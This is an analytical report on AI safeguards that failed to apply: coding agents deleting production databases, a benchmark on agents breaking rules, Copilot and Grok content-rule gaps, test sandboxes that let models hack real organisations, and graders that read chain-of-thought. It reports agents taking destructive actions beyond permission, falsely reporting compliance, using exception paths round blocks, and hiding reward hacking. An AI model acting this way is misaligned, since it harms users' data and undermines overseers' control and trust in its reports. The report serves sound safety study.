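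Replit's changes took longer to reach older apps. Under the previous system, a copied app and its original could share one database. Replit ended the last of these shared setups on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident.

The second remedy was a planning-only mode, which Replit (2025) released on 5 September. In Replit's *Plan Mode*, the user can discuss the project while the agent leaves code and data unchanged. If this mode had existed during the freeze, Lemkin could have used it to keep talking to the agent without risking the database. But once the user approves a plan, the agent switches to building, and any freeze is again only an instruction in the conversation. The protection also depends on whether Replit withholds the agent's tools in this mode or only instructs the model not to use them, and its guide does not specify which. SaaStr doubted that the mode would enforce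 a freeze.

Replit also improved its rollbacks and gave the agent access to its documentation. Neither change would have stopped the deletion, but access to the documentation would probably have corrected the false claim about recovery. By default, a rollback does not restore the database, and Replit requires a separate procedure for restoring production data.

### A second deletion, in April 2026

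On 24 April 2026 another coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records of customers who had come to collect cars.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes (Financial Express, *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*). The volume held the live database and its backups,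 and deleting it took nine seconds.

This case also had a written rule. In a later message, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a command to a cloud provider, though the agent treated the deletion as a violation. Whoever writes such a rule has to foresee the action and then rely on the model to apply the rule, and here the writer had not foreseen the action.

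PocketOS did have an enforced permission, but it was much broader than the founder, Jer Crane, believed. He said he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Staff at Knight Capital were also wrong about what a component in their own system would do with a valid command.

Railway's own safeguard covered only deletions made through its website. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing those volumes, but the programming interface that the agent used erased them at once. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that the company recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The delay protects the data whatever the agent has read or misunderstood, provided that somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours.

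### How often agents break explicit rules

Two incidents cannot give a rate, but *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured one by giving 12 openly available language models office work in seven simulated organisations. In each of 97 scenarios, an agent could complete the task only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim that was on hold for a fraud review. Nobody was available to grant an exception, so the correct response was to stop and report. Software checked whether the agent had touched the protected item, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account.

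They put the same rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also ran each task with and without "persistence", meaning instructions to finish the job and up to six automatic reminders when the agent stopped early. The table gives the average share of runs in which the agents broke the rule.

| Where the rule stood | Without persistence | With persistence |
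|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

With persistence, the rate for rules in documents ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b.

In 98.3 per cent of the document violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. As with a correct readback, stating the rule did not ensure that the agent followed it.

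Lemkin gave his order directly, so the top row fits his case better. If each conflict between a rule and a task carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one violation in *n* conflicts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 4.7 per cent, there is a roughly even chance of at least one violation in fifteen conflicts. This is only a rough guide, because real conflicts are unlikely to be independent and 4.7 per cent is an average across models that differ.

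The benchmark does not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, where most tasks can be finished without breaking any. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they used prompts to make the agents persistent, so a model trained for long autonomous work might behave differently. An earlier test, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), sets up a similar conflict, in which breaking a rule helps the agent meet a performance target.

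The final reports were also unreliable. In about a third (60) of the 178 violations that occurred only with persistence, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. It disclosed the violation, with or without an excuse, in 67. The sample included up to ten cases per model and rule position, so these shares do not describe all violations.

Some of the simulated tools refused the forbidden action but offered an emergency option to anyone who typed a reason. In 52 of the 178 cases, the agent found the normal path blocked and took an exception path. Because the agent could lift such a block by itself, the block restricted it hardly more than an instruction would.

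### Human contractors and the cost of tight permissions

People also break such orders, as the officers on the Herald did. Lee and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so their rates cannot show that agents are worse than contractors. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane, not the agent, for the PocketOS deletion.

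The comparison is a better argument for limiting permissions than for leaving them unlimited. A careful company does not give a new contractor the right to delete its customer records and then just ask them not to. Lemkin and Crane both gave an agent that kind of access without realising it. Blaming them is partly fair, but it does not change the default settings for the next user.

The loss of usefulness is a stronger objection. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a programmer describes giving his coding agent every permission so that he could watch it work. He hardly used the planning mode of the time because its repeated requests for approval annoyed him. People may therefore switch off a control that constantly interrupts them. The instructions that keep an agent working through a long job involve a similar trade-off, because they also raised the rate of violations.

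How much permission requirements hinder an agent depends on which actions they cover. An agent can write and test code without the right to erase live data, so withholding that right hinders it little. Where deletion is part of the job, a delay like Railway's lets the agent delete data and leaves time to undo a mistake. Approval works best when requests are rare enough for people to read them, and Replit's check before publishing comes closer to this than a prompt before every command.

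## AI content rules applied on some routes and not on others: Copilot and Grok

A rule built into software applies only to requests that pass through that software. The delay that could have protected PocketOS's database, for example, covered the cloud provider's website but not its programming interface. Microsoft's assistant Copilot and Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, had similar gaps early in 2026. Copilot summarised confidential e-mails that customers had excluded from its answers, but only those in two mail folders. X announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but reporters still found it producing sexualised images.

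A *deployment surface* is a way of reaching an AI model, such as an app, a website or a button inside another product. An *enforcement point* is where software applies a rule. A model with six surfaces may have one enforcement point that they all share, a separate one for each, or enforcement points for three surfaces and none for the others.

### Confidential e-mails in two folders

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the documents and e-mails that their employer stores with Microsoft. Employers can exclude some of this material from the answers with data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which companies have mostly used to stop confidential files from leaving the organisation.

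An order that Copilot leave an e-mail alone takes effect in stages. First, a person or an automatic rule puts a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on the message. The label does not stop Copilot by itself. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" without any Copilot rule covering that label. An administrator must therefore write a rule that forbids Copilot to process anything with the label. According to Microsoft's documentation, a change to such a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. After that, when Copilot collects items that the user has permission to open, software compares their labels with the rule. If an item matches, Copilot may list it as a source but may not use its contents.

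Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of the rule. The tester sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented Project Bunny and asked Copilot about the project. Microsoft had already repaired the tester's system, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

Before the repair, Copilot summarised some emails labelled confidential even where a DLP policy was in place. Microsoft confirmed this in a notice to administrators dated 3 February 2026, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. It blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, so when one employee sent another a confidential message, Copilot could read the sender's copy but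 not the recipient's, although both carried the same label.

In STAMP's terms, the administrator was the controller and gave the right command. The actuator was the software that compares labels with rules, and it did not carry out the command in those two folders. Microsoft did not disclose whether the software skipped the comparison there or did it incorrectly.

### Twenty-nine days

Microsoft logged the problem on 3 February, and within three hours its engineers had found the faulty code and begun distributing a correction, according to a log described in The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. A week later Microsoft dated the start of the problem to 21 January. It was still distributing the correction on 19 February, so for a time some servers had the new code and others did not, as at Knight Capital. Microsoft expected to finish by 24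 February.

Microsoft took 13 of the 29 days from 21 January to 19 February to log the fault, and the other 16 to get the correction to customers. Diagnosis took only a few hours, so speeding it up would have saved very little time. Earlier detection or faster distribution could have saved a week or more.

The fault may have begun before 21 January. Office365ITPros gives that date as the day customers first reported the problem, but The Stack found it unclear whether the date referred to those reports or to an update that had broken the rule. If it was the date of the reports, the fault began earlier. It cannot have begun before the policy covered e-mail, a change Microsoft (2025) scheduled for June to September 2025. The fault could therefore have lasted between about one month and eight months.

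Microsoft told reporters that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible because Copilot searches with the permissions of the person asking, and people can read their own drafts. According to Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, the fault also appeared on an NHS England IT support dashboard. NHS England said that the e-mails stayed accessible only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could also read whole threads in the two folders, including messages from other people.

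The harm was probably small, but customers had instructed Copilot not to use the material even when the user could open it. That rule could, for example, keep a confidential figure out of a summary that the user then pasted elsewhere. Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were affected when Knutsson reported on the case in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, but it had tagged the notice as an advisory, which usually means limited scope.

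Administrators had little chance of noticing the fault from their own records, because a DLP alert appears only when a rule matches something. A day without alerts could mean that the software had not checked e-mails against the rule, or that Copilot had not touched any confidential ones. The captain of the Herald of Free Enterprise had the same difficulty because his crew reported only problems.

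### A policy extended one route at a time

The DLP policy was supposed to cover labelled messages in Sent Items. Copilot could still access other material because Microsoft had not yet extended the policy to it. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025) explains that each app must check whether a DLP policy exists and which labels it names, so the policy has no effect in an app until programmers add that check.

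| Date | What the policy came to cover | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (preview) | Copilot Chat, for labelled files in Microsoft's online storage | Copilot used on the page of a Word document |
| May 2025 (preview) | Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Some chat questions in the desktop version of Word |
| June to September 2025 | Labelled e-mails in Copilot Chat | E-mails sent before 1 January 2025 |
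| March 2026 (announced) | Labelled files stored anywhere, when open in an Office app | Calendar invitations, and files that users upload with a question |
| November 2026 (in progress) | Cowork, a newer Copilot product | Sensitive files in Cowork that nobody has labelled |

During the 2025 preview, Microsoft warned that Copilot would refuse to summarise a labelled document in the chat but would summarise it if the same user asked on the document's own page, even though the label and the rule were the same.

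The change announced in March 2026 shows how a rule can come to depend on the route without anyone intending it. Microsoft (2026) explained that a cloud service behind the Office apps had been looking up each file's label by its web address in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. A file on the user's own computer has no such address, so the service that had to enforce the rule could not find a "Confidential" label on it, even though Word could read the label. Microsoft fixed this by having Word pass the label to the service directly.

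Microsoft was still extending DLP in November 2026, to Cowork, older Office file formats and more websites (Hoitingh, *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, 2026). It plans a further control for January 2027 that would keep Cowork from using files that Microsoft's systems have classified as sensitive but nobody has labelled, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

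### What X announced for Grok

Complaints about Grok also began after a new route was added. Just before Christmas 2025, the company introduced an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on X, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă" oameni, după scandalul „deepfake"-urilor generate de Grok*. Some used it to remove people's clothes without their consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X.

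People could use Grok through its account on X, which answers in public, or through a separate service run by Musk's AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI). The restrictions arrived piecemeal.

| Date | Route | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | X | A warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences |
| About a week later | Grok's image functions | A first limit on generating and editing images |
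| 14 January | Grok account on X | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, for any user; image functions for paying subscribers only |
| 14 January | Routes named in the announcement, in countries where such images are illegal | No generating of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing |
| January, after talks with Ofcom | Separate Grok service | No generating or viewing of real people in revealing clothing |
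| By October | Separate Grok service, for UK internet addresses | No viewing, generating or sharing of pornographic content with its image tools |

The early warning, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), was an instruction to users, not a restriction on the software. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the first technical limit came the week before the main announcement.

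According to DW, X's safety team said in that announcement that it had taken technical steps to stop the Grok account from altering photographs to put real people in revealing clothes, and that this applied to paying subscribers too. The separate ban on generating such images depended on the law of the user's country. Press accounts of its scope differ. Gujarat Samachar's *Elon Musk's X to stop Grok AI from undressing images after backlash* (2026) quotes a sentence that lists particular routes, starting with the Grok account, while AFP's summary, carried in Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), says the ban applies to all Grok and X users.

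The limits described in the text were narrower than the headlines suggested, and a reader of the headlines could reasonably have concluded that Grok no longer made such pictures anywhere. Editing and generating pictures had different rules, and one of those rules applied only in some countries.

### What reporters and regulators found afterwards

The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the ban applied to the X version of Grok and mentioned several reports that it was not yet working. TechSpot cited reports that people could get round it easily. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters also found Grok still generating sexualised images of people, even when told that the subject had not consented. CNA does not say which route Reuters used, so the finding may concern a route the ban did not cover.

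Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, and California opened an investigation, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. A national block is crude, but within the country it covers every version of the chatbot that the authorities include, whatever restrictions its maker has set.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X has not complied, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before a final decision.

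Ofcom's powers had a similar gap. It could investigate images made with the Grok account on X, but not the creation of illegal images within the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. The company restricted the separate service anyway after Ofcom approached it. Ofcom is still monitoring those restrictions and discussing with the company how the Act applies more widely.

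The investigation also found a route that nobody had been complaining about. X was supposed to hide pornography from accounts whose users had not proved they were adults, but in certain circumstances these accounts could still see it. X then changed its service so that the restriction applied consistently. Ofcom found the problem by using its formal powers to collect evidence, which is a much stronger form of feedback than the company's announcements.

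The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December 2026. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms have to assess the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok's three variants and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have included it. The Commission has not ruled on this. If it agrees, X will have failed at the step before enforcement, since a company cannot attach a safeguard to a route missing from its list of risks.

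One of X's reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse images on the platform as a "low risk item". That judgement may have been defensible for images that people uploaded, but it did not account for a tool built into the same site that could make new ones.

### A defect, or a rule that covered too little?

The e-mail fault is fairly easy to classify because Microsoft publishes a list of what its policy covers. The list includes labelled e-mails sent since 1 January 2025, with no exception for Sent Items or Drafts, so Copilot is defective if it summarises one. The policy does not cover calendar invitations. If Copilot summarises a labelled invitation, it is working as documented, and the administrator has relied on protection that Microsoft never offered.

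Office365ITPros wanted Microsoft to publish a report on the incident, partly to learn whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change. If it had always existed, Microsoft left out those two folders when it extended the policy to e-mail. The classification would then change, because the case would look more like Grok's.

The public knew of Grok's rule only from the wording of the announcement. If Grok produced a prohibited image after 14 January, the user's route may have had no rule, the rule may not yet have reached the server that handled the request, or the software may have applied the rule and misjudged the picture. The remedies are, respectively, to extend the rule, to distribute it faster and to improve the filter, and choosing the wrong one will help little.

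The Washington Times's account, from a day after the announcement, is consistent with a slow rollout of the rule. The later measures for the separate service suggest that the rule did not cover some routes at first. Either an uncovered route or a poor filter could explain Reuters' finding. If the separate service had its restriction from January, as Ofcom reports, a poor filter becomes a more likely explanation for any images Grok made there later. The usual reading of the case is that X announced a rule for all of Grok but applied it at only some enforcement points. This is plausible but unproven. A regulator could test it by sending the same requests through every route on the same day, repeating them two weeks later, and asking the company for records showing whether the filter ran.

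How STAMP classifies the failure depends on whose command is analyzed. If X's safety team meant to restrict only the Grok account, its command took effect but was too narrow, which STAMP classes as an unsafe control action. Governments had wanted the images to stop, and from their side the company carried out the demand incompletely. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards were deliberately removed or never built, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Some of her evidence comes from allegations in lawsuits, which no court had settled. She also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A team that small would have struggled to check every route even with the best intentions.

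### Rules attached to routes, data or models

A company adds a route to make its model useful somewhere new, and the route works without the rule. Customers are much less likely to notice a missing policy check than a button that does nothing. Unless somebody makes the check a condition of launch, the company adds the rule later, as happened with Copilot in Word and Grok's image editing. Companies can also keep adding routes indefinitely, as Cowork shows.

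A rule can instead be attached to the data through a sensitivity label, which stays with a file when the file moves. Any program that respects labels can then apply the rule without knowing where the file came from. Kusenberg (2026) explains in *Copilot Created the Document* that, since July 2026, files Copilot generates have inherited the highest label found in the material it used, so a summary of a confidential report no longer starts out unlabelled. But Kusenberg points out that inheritance only classifies what Copilot produces, and DLP is still needed to keep Copilot away from the source material.

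A label works only if the programs that read it follow it. Encryption is stronger, because a program without the key cannot read the contents by any route. But encryption helps little when Copilot works with the permissions of a user who has the key, unless the label also limits what that user's programs may do with the text. Bertram therefore tells administrators to check the usage rights that a label grants as well as the DLP rule.

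Labels would have done little to protect the people in the photographs Grok edited. The photographs were ordinary, with no indication of what their subjects allowed, and often someone else had posted them. The rule applied to the edited image, so X could not have enforced it by labeling the original.

Attaching the rule to the model means training the model to refuse. The refusal then applies on every route, including ones nobody has thought of yet, which is an advantage over a check in each app. But a trained refusal makes a forbidden output less likely without ruling it out. Jason Lemkin's written freeze had the same limit with his coding agent. Training also works poorly for rules that depend on the user's country or employer. A model cannot learn in training that one company excludes its "Personal" files, or that a law changed last week.

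### One checkpoint for every route

An alternative is a single enforcement point that every request or answer has to pass. Microsoft already has something close to this for part of Copilot. Its notice about the messages users see when a policy blocks content lists several surfaces that share one chat system, including Copilot Chat and Copilot in Teams, the Edge browser and Outlook on the web. A check in that shared system covers all of them, along with any new surface built on it. For Grok, the equivalent would be a filter on every finished image before any route delivers it.

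A mistake in a shared check affects everyone who depends on it. Microsoft runs Copilot for customers around the world, and in January those customers had no copy of the software to test before it changed. Harry Mylonas, who works on the governance of cloud systems, told The Stack that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push." If each app had its own check, a fault in one would leave the others working, and the difference between them might reveal the fault.

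The Copilot case supports both sides of this argument. Microsoft's fix took weeks to roll out, but customers did not have to do anything to receive it. When a rule is missing from ten routes, somebody has to write, test and distribute ten corrections.

A central check also needs enough information to judge each case. An image filter that serves every country needs the user's location and the local law, and a rule for e-mails needs the label, the employer's policy and the date the e-mail was sent. Engineers must build every route to pass this information to the check, so a route can still cause errors. This happened with the Office apps when the cloud service did not receive the labels of local files. The designers must also decide what happens when the check fails. If it blocks everything, Copilot stops working for everyone, and if it lets everything through, the rule is no longer applied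 on any route.

Some traffic will never reach the checkpoint, because agents that work on a user's own computer can open files directly. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity compares keeping sensitive data out of their reach to "a game of Whac-a-Mole". He recommends assuming that agents will find such data and focusing on detecting this and reacting quickly. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so the advice suits its business, but the 13 days that passed before Microsoft logged the e-mail fault support his emphasis on detection.

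Detection alone often comes too late to stop data from leaving. In a survey of more than 433 IT professionals, the software had blocked the data before it left in only 16 per cent of reported DLP detections, according to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*. The Cloud Security Alliance ran the survey with a company that sells a competing kind of DLP. A Gartner analyst interviewed by IT Brew would add restrictions closer to the data, such as limits on which environments people and AI systems can enter.

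A shared checkpoint, labels on the data and regular testing work better together than any one of them alone, because each can make up for faults in the others. Testing takes little work. The Project Bunny check of the rule needed one labelled message and one question to Copilot. Office365ITPros remarked that Sent Items was an obvious folder to test, since every confidential message someone sends ends up there. An administrator could keep a labelled message in each folder and ask about it on every surface after each update, including surfaces added since the last test.

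## AI laboratories' own rules that their test and training software did not apply

In 2026 several AI companies found that their laboratory software had not applied rules the companies had set. One rule was meant to keep tests of hacking ability off the internet, and another was meant to stop the programs that score a model during training from reading the model's reasoning. Staff believed both rules were in force, and the tests and the training ran normally without them. An administrator can check Copilot's e-mail rule with one labelled message, but customers could not check these rules because only the companies and their contractors ran the software.

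### Tests that were meant to run offline

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack. A common method is the *capture-the-flag challenge*, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine. The test should run in a *sandbox*, a sealed computing environment. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the model can do without them, so the sandbox is the main protection for everyone else.

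On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during some challenges run with Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv. The instructions to each model stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the sandbox had a live connection, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

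Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. OpenAI reported a similar case with Irregular. This was separate from the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox that really was sealed.

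| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reaches real systems during a test |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed first |
| May | Gemini enters the systems of three companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search its old test records and stops its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has found three incidents |
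| 27 July | Anthropic contacts Irregular and the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular tells the developers affected |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a newspaper report |

The first known incident was in January and the tests stopped on 23 July, so some environments were open at least some of the time over about six months. The fault could be older, because an open connection does no harm until a model uses it. Once Anthropic looked, it found three incidents within a day. Nearly all the delay was therefore in detecting the problem, as it was at Knight Capital.

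The first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic found those in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the January incident was among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, an automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and a second scan, by Claude, found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

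### Why an open connection raised no alarm

Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search reached the three organisations. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. If reviewers sample a share *s* of transcripts at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of six bad runs is

1 − (1 − *s*)^6

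A sample of one transcript in a hundred would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including a bad run, and a sample of one in ten about a 47 per cent chance. The reviewer, human or automated, would still have had to recognise it.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the problem was hard to recognise because the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It adds that ordinary monitoring software flags nearly everything in the records of a hacking test, because attacking is the task. But Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record, in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

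Irregular's explanation is sound for anyone trying to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. But monitoring a sealed environment is easier, because any traffic to an outside address is wrong, whatever its purpose. A log of network connections would have shown such traffic without anyone having to interpret the model's behaviour. Transcripts are less reliable, as the 9.2 million flagged ones suggest, because they can mention web addresses that the model never contacted. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar asked whether anyone had collected such network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them (Casar (2026)). He had asked a similar question in August without getting an answer.

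Even more simply, someone could have tried to reach an outside address from inside each environment before the first run, without involving the model. Reading transcripts reveals the fault only after a model has used the open connection, and only if the reader picks the right transcript.

### Who had misunderstood what

In STAMP's terms, Anthropic was the controller, its command was to run the tests offline, and Irregular's environment was the actuator. Anthropic described both a "misunderstanding" between the companies and a "misconfiguration" of the machines, which suggest different failures. If Irregular thought the test was supposed to have internet access, the command was lost in communication, but if Irregular also thought the test was offline, the command arrived and the environment did not carry it out.

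The second reading fits better, because both companies say they did not know the connection was open. However, Irregular's first planned improvement is a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings". This suggests that the agreement about internet access had also been loose. Some of Irregular's tests need the internet, since real attackers use it, so a technician could not assume that a given test would be offline. Trying the connection would reveal either a misunderstanding or a wrongly configured machine, whereas a written specification would only address the misunderstanding.

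The two companies also disagree about how widespread the fault was. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the fault was in something that several scenarios shared, and withdrawing one scenario would not have removed it. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one.

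Anthropic could also have applied its rule through the written instructions to the model. Instead of forbidding internet use, the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, and they did not list which systems belonged to the exercise. The statement turned out to be false, and it gave the models grounds for treating whatever they reached as part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied with the connection open. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions and to state what is in scope (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

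A written instruction can fail, as Jason Lemkin's code freeze did, so the new practices add several other checks. Before every evaluation, partners should verify that the sandbox is sealed and have the model try to get out under close supervision. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for another way. A monitor should follow each run as it happens, alert a human if the model leaves its scope, and end the exercise. Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

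It also searched its internal tests and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems. So Irregular was not alone in running tests whose actual set-up differed from the intended one.

### Graders that could see the reasoning

Current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Developers read it, or have software read it, for signs of misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, explains why this is useful. Models trained by trial and error often learn *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The only general remedy had been human monitoring, which becomes impractical as the models' work grows longer and more complex.

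The reasoning is useful for this purpose only if training has not taught the model to make it look good. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a programming task gives 1 point for passing a test and 0 for failing, and that the model can pass by altering the test. If the grader also sees the reasoning and takes off half a point when it mentions cheating, the possible scores are:

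| What the model does | Grader sees only the result | Grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails honestly | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and does not mention it | 1 | 1 |

When a grader sees only the result, cheating earns reward, but the model gains nothing by concealing it, and a monitor can read about it in the model's reasoning. When the grader also sees the reasoning, the highest-reward behaviour on a hard task is to cheat without mentioning it, so training would remove the evidence and leave the cheating. Developers therefore try to keep reasoning away from graders. Anthropic gives the same concern, that grading the reasoning teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning.

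Anthropic nevertheless exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview in around 8 per cent of training episodes (single attempts at a task), according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood counted this as at least the second independent incident of the kind at Anthropic. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the same share of episodes, as Redwood noted in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

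That review concerned a similar admission by OpenAI. Graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and for two smaller models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI discovered the fault because it had built a new automated system that exposed it.

Anthropic traced its own leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. It also found other problems caused by accumulated untidy code. In April 2026 it froze all changes to those environments for about a month. Every reward and environment now has to follow an agreed specification, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, but this figure does not measure the leak because it also covers problems such as broken tasks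 and openings for reward hacking.

How much damage the exposure did is uncertain. It depends on more than the share of episodes affected, since a grader that receives the reasoning but scores only the final result puts little pressure on it. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read its models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with that analysis. Researchers can test for damage by setting tasks on which they can detect cheating by other means and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. This works less well for misbehaviour that nobody can detect independently, which is where the reasoning would be most useful. Redwood argued that the failure at Anthropic significantly lowered confidence that the model's reasoning would show an intention to misbehave.

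Both failures appear in Anthropic's investigation of the hacking tests. In July, relying on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic wrote that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original test with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. A new monitor that reads the reasoning after the fact would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it judged from the text that no real harm was occurring.

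An early version of Opus 4.6 was involved in the January incident, and graders saw some of the model's reasoning during its training. Nobody has shown that this exposure affected the early version's reasoning, but it is another reason not to take the written account at face value.

### Why nobody notices a missing rule

On 14 August Anthropic disclosed a third lapse, in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its rating of the risk. Anthropic's previous risk report came out in February, while the filters were still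 off for those conversations.

All three rules forbid something that rarely happens or that nobody sees. Most models solved their challenges inside the sandbox whether or not the connection was open. Graders returned scores whether or not they had received the reasoning, and contractors got their answers with or without the filter. The software usually looked the same whether or not it applied the rule, so nobody had a reason to complain.

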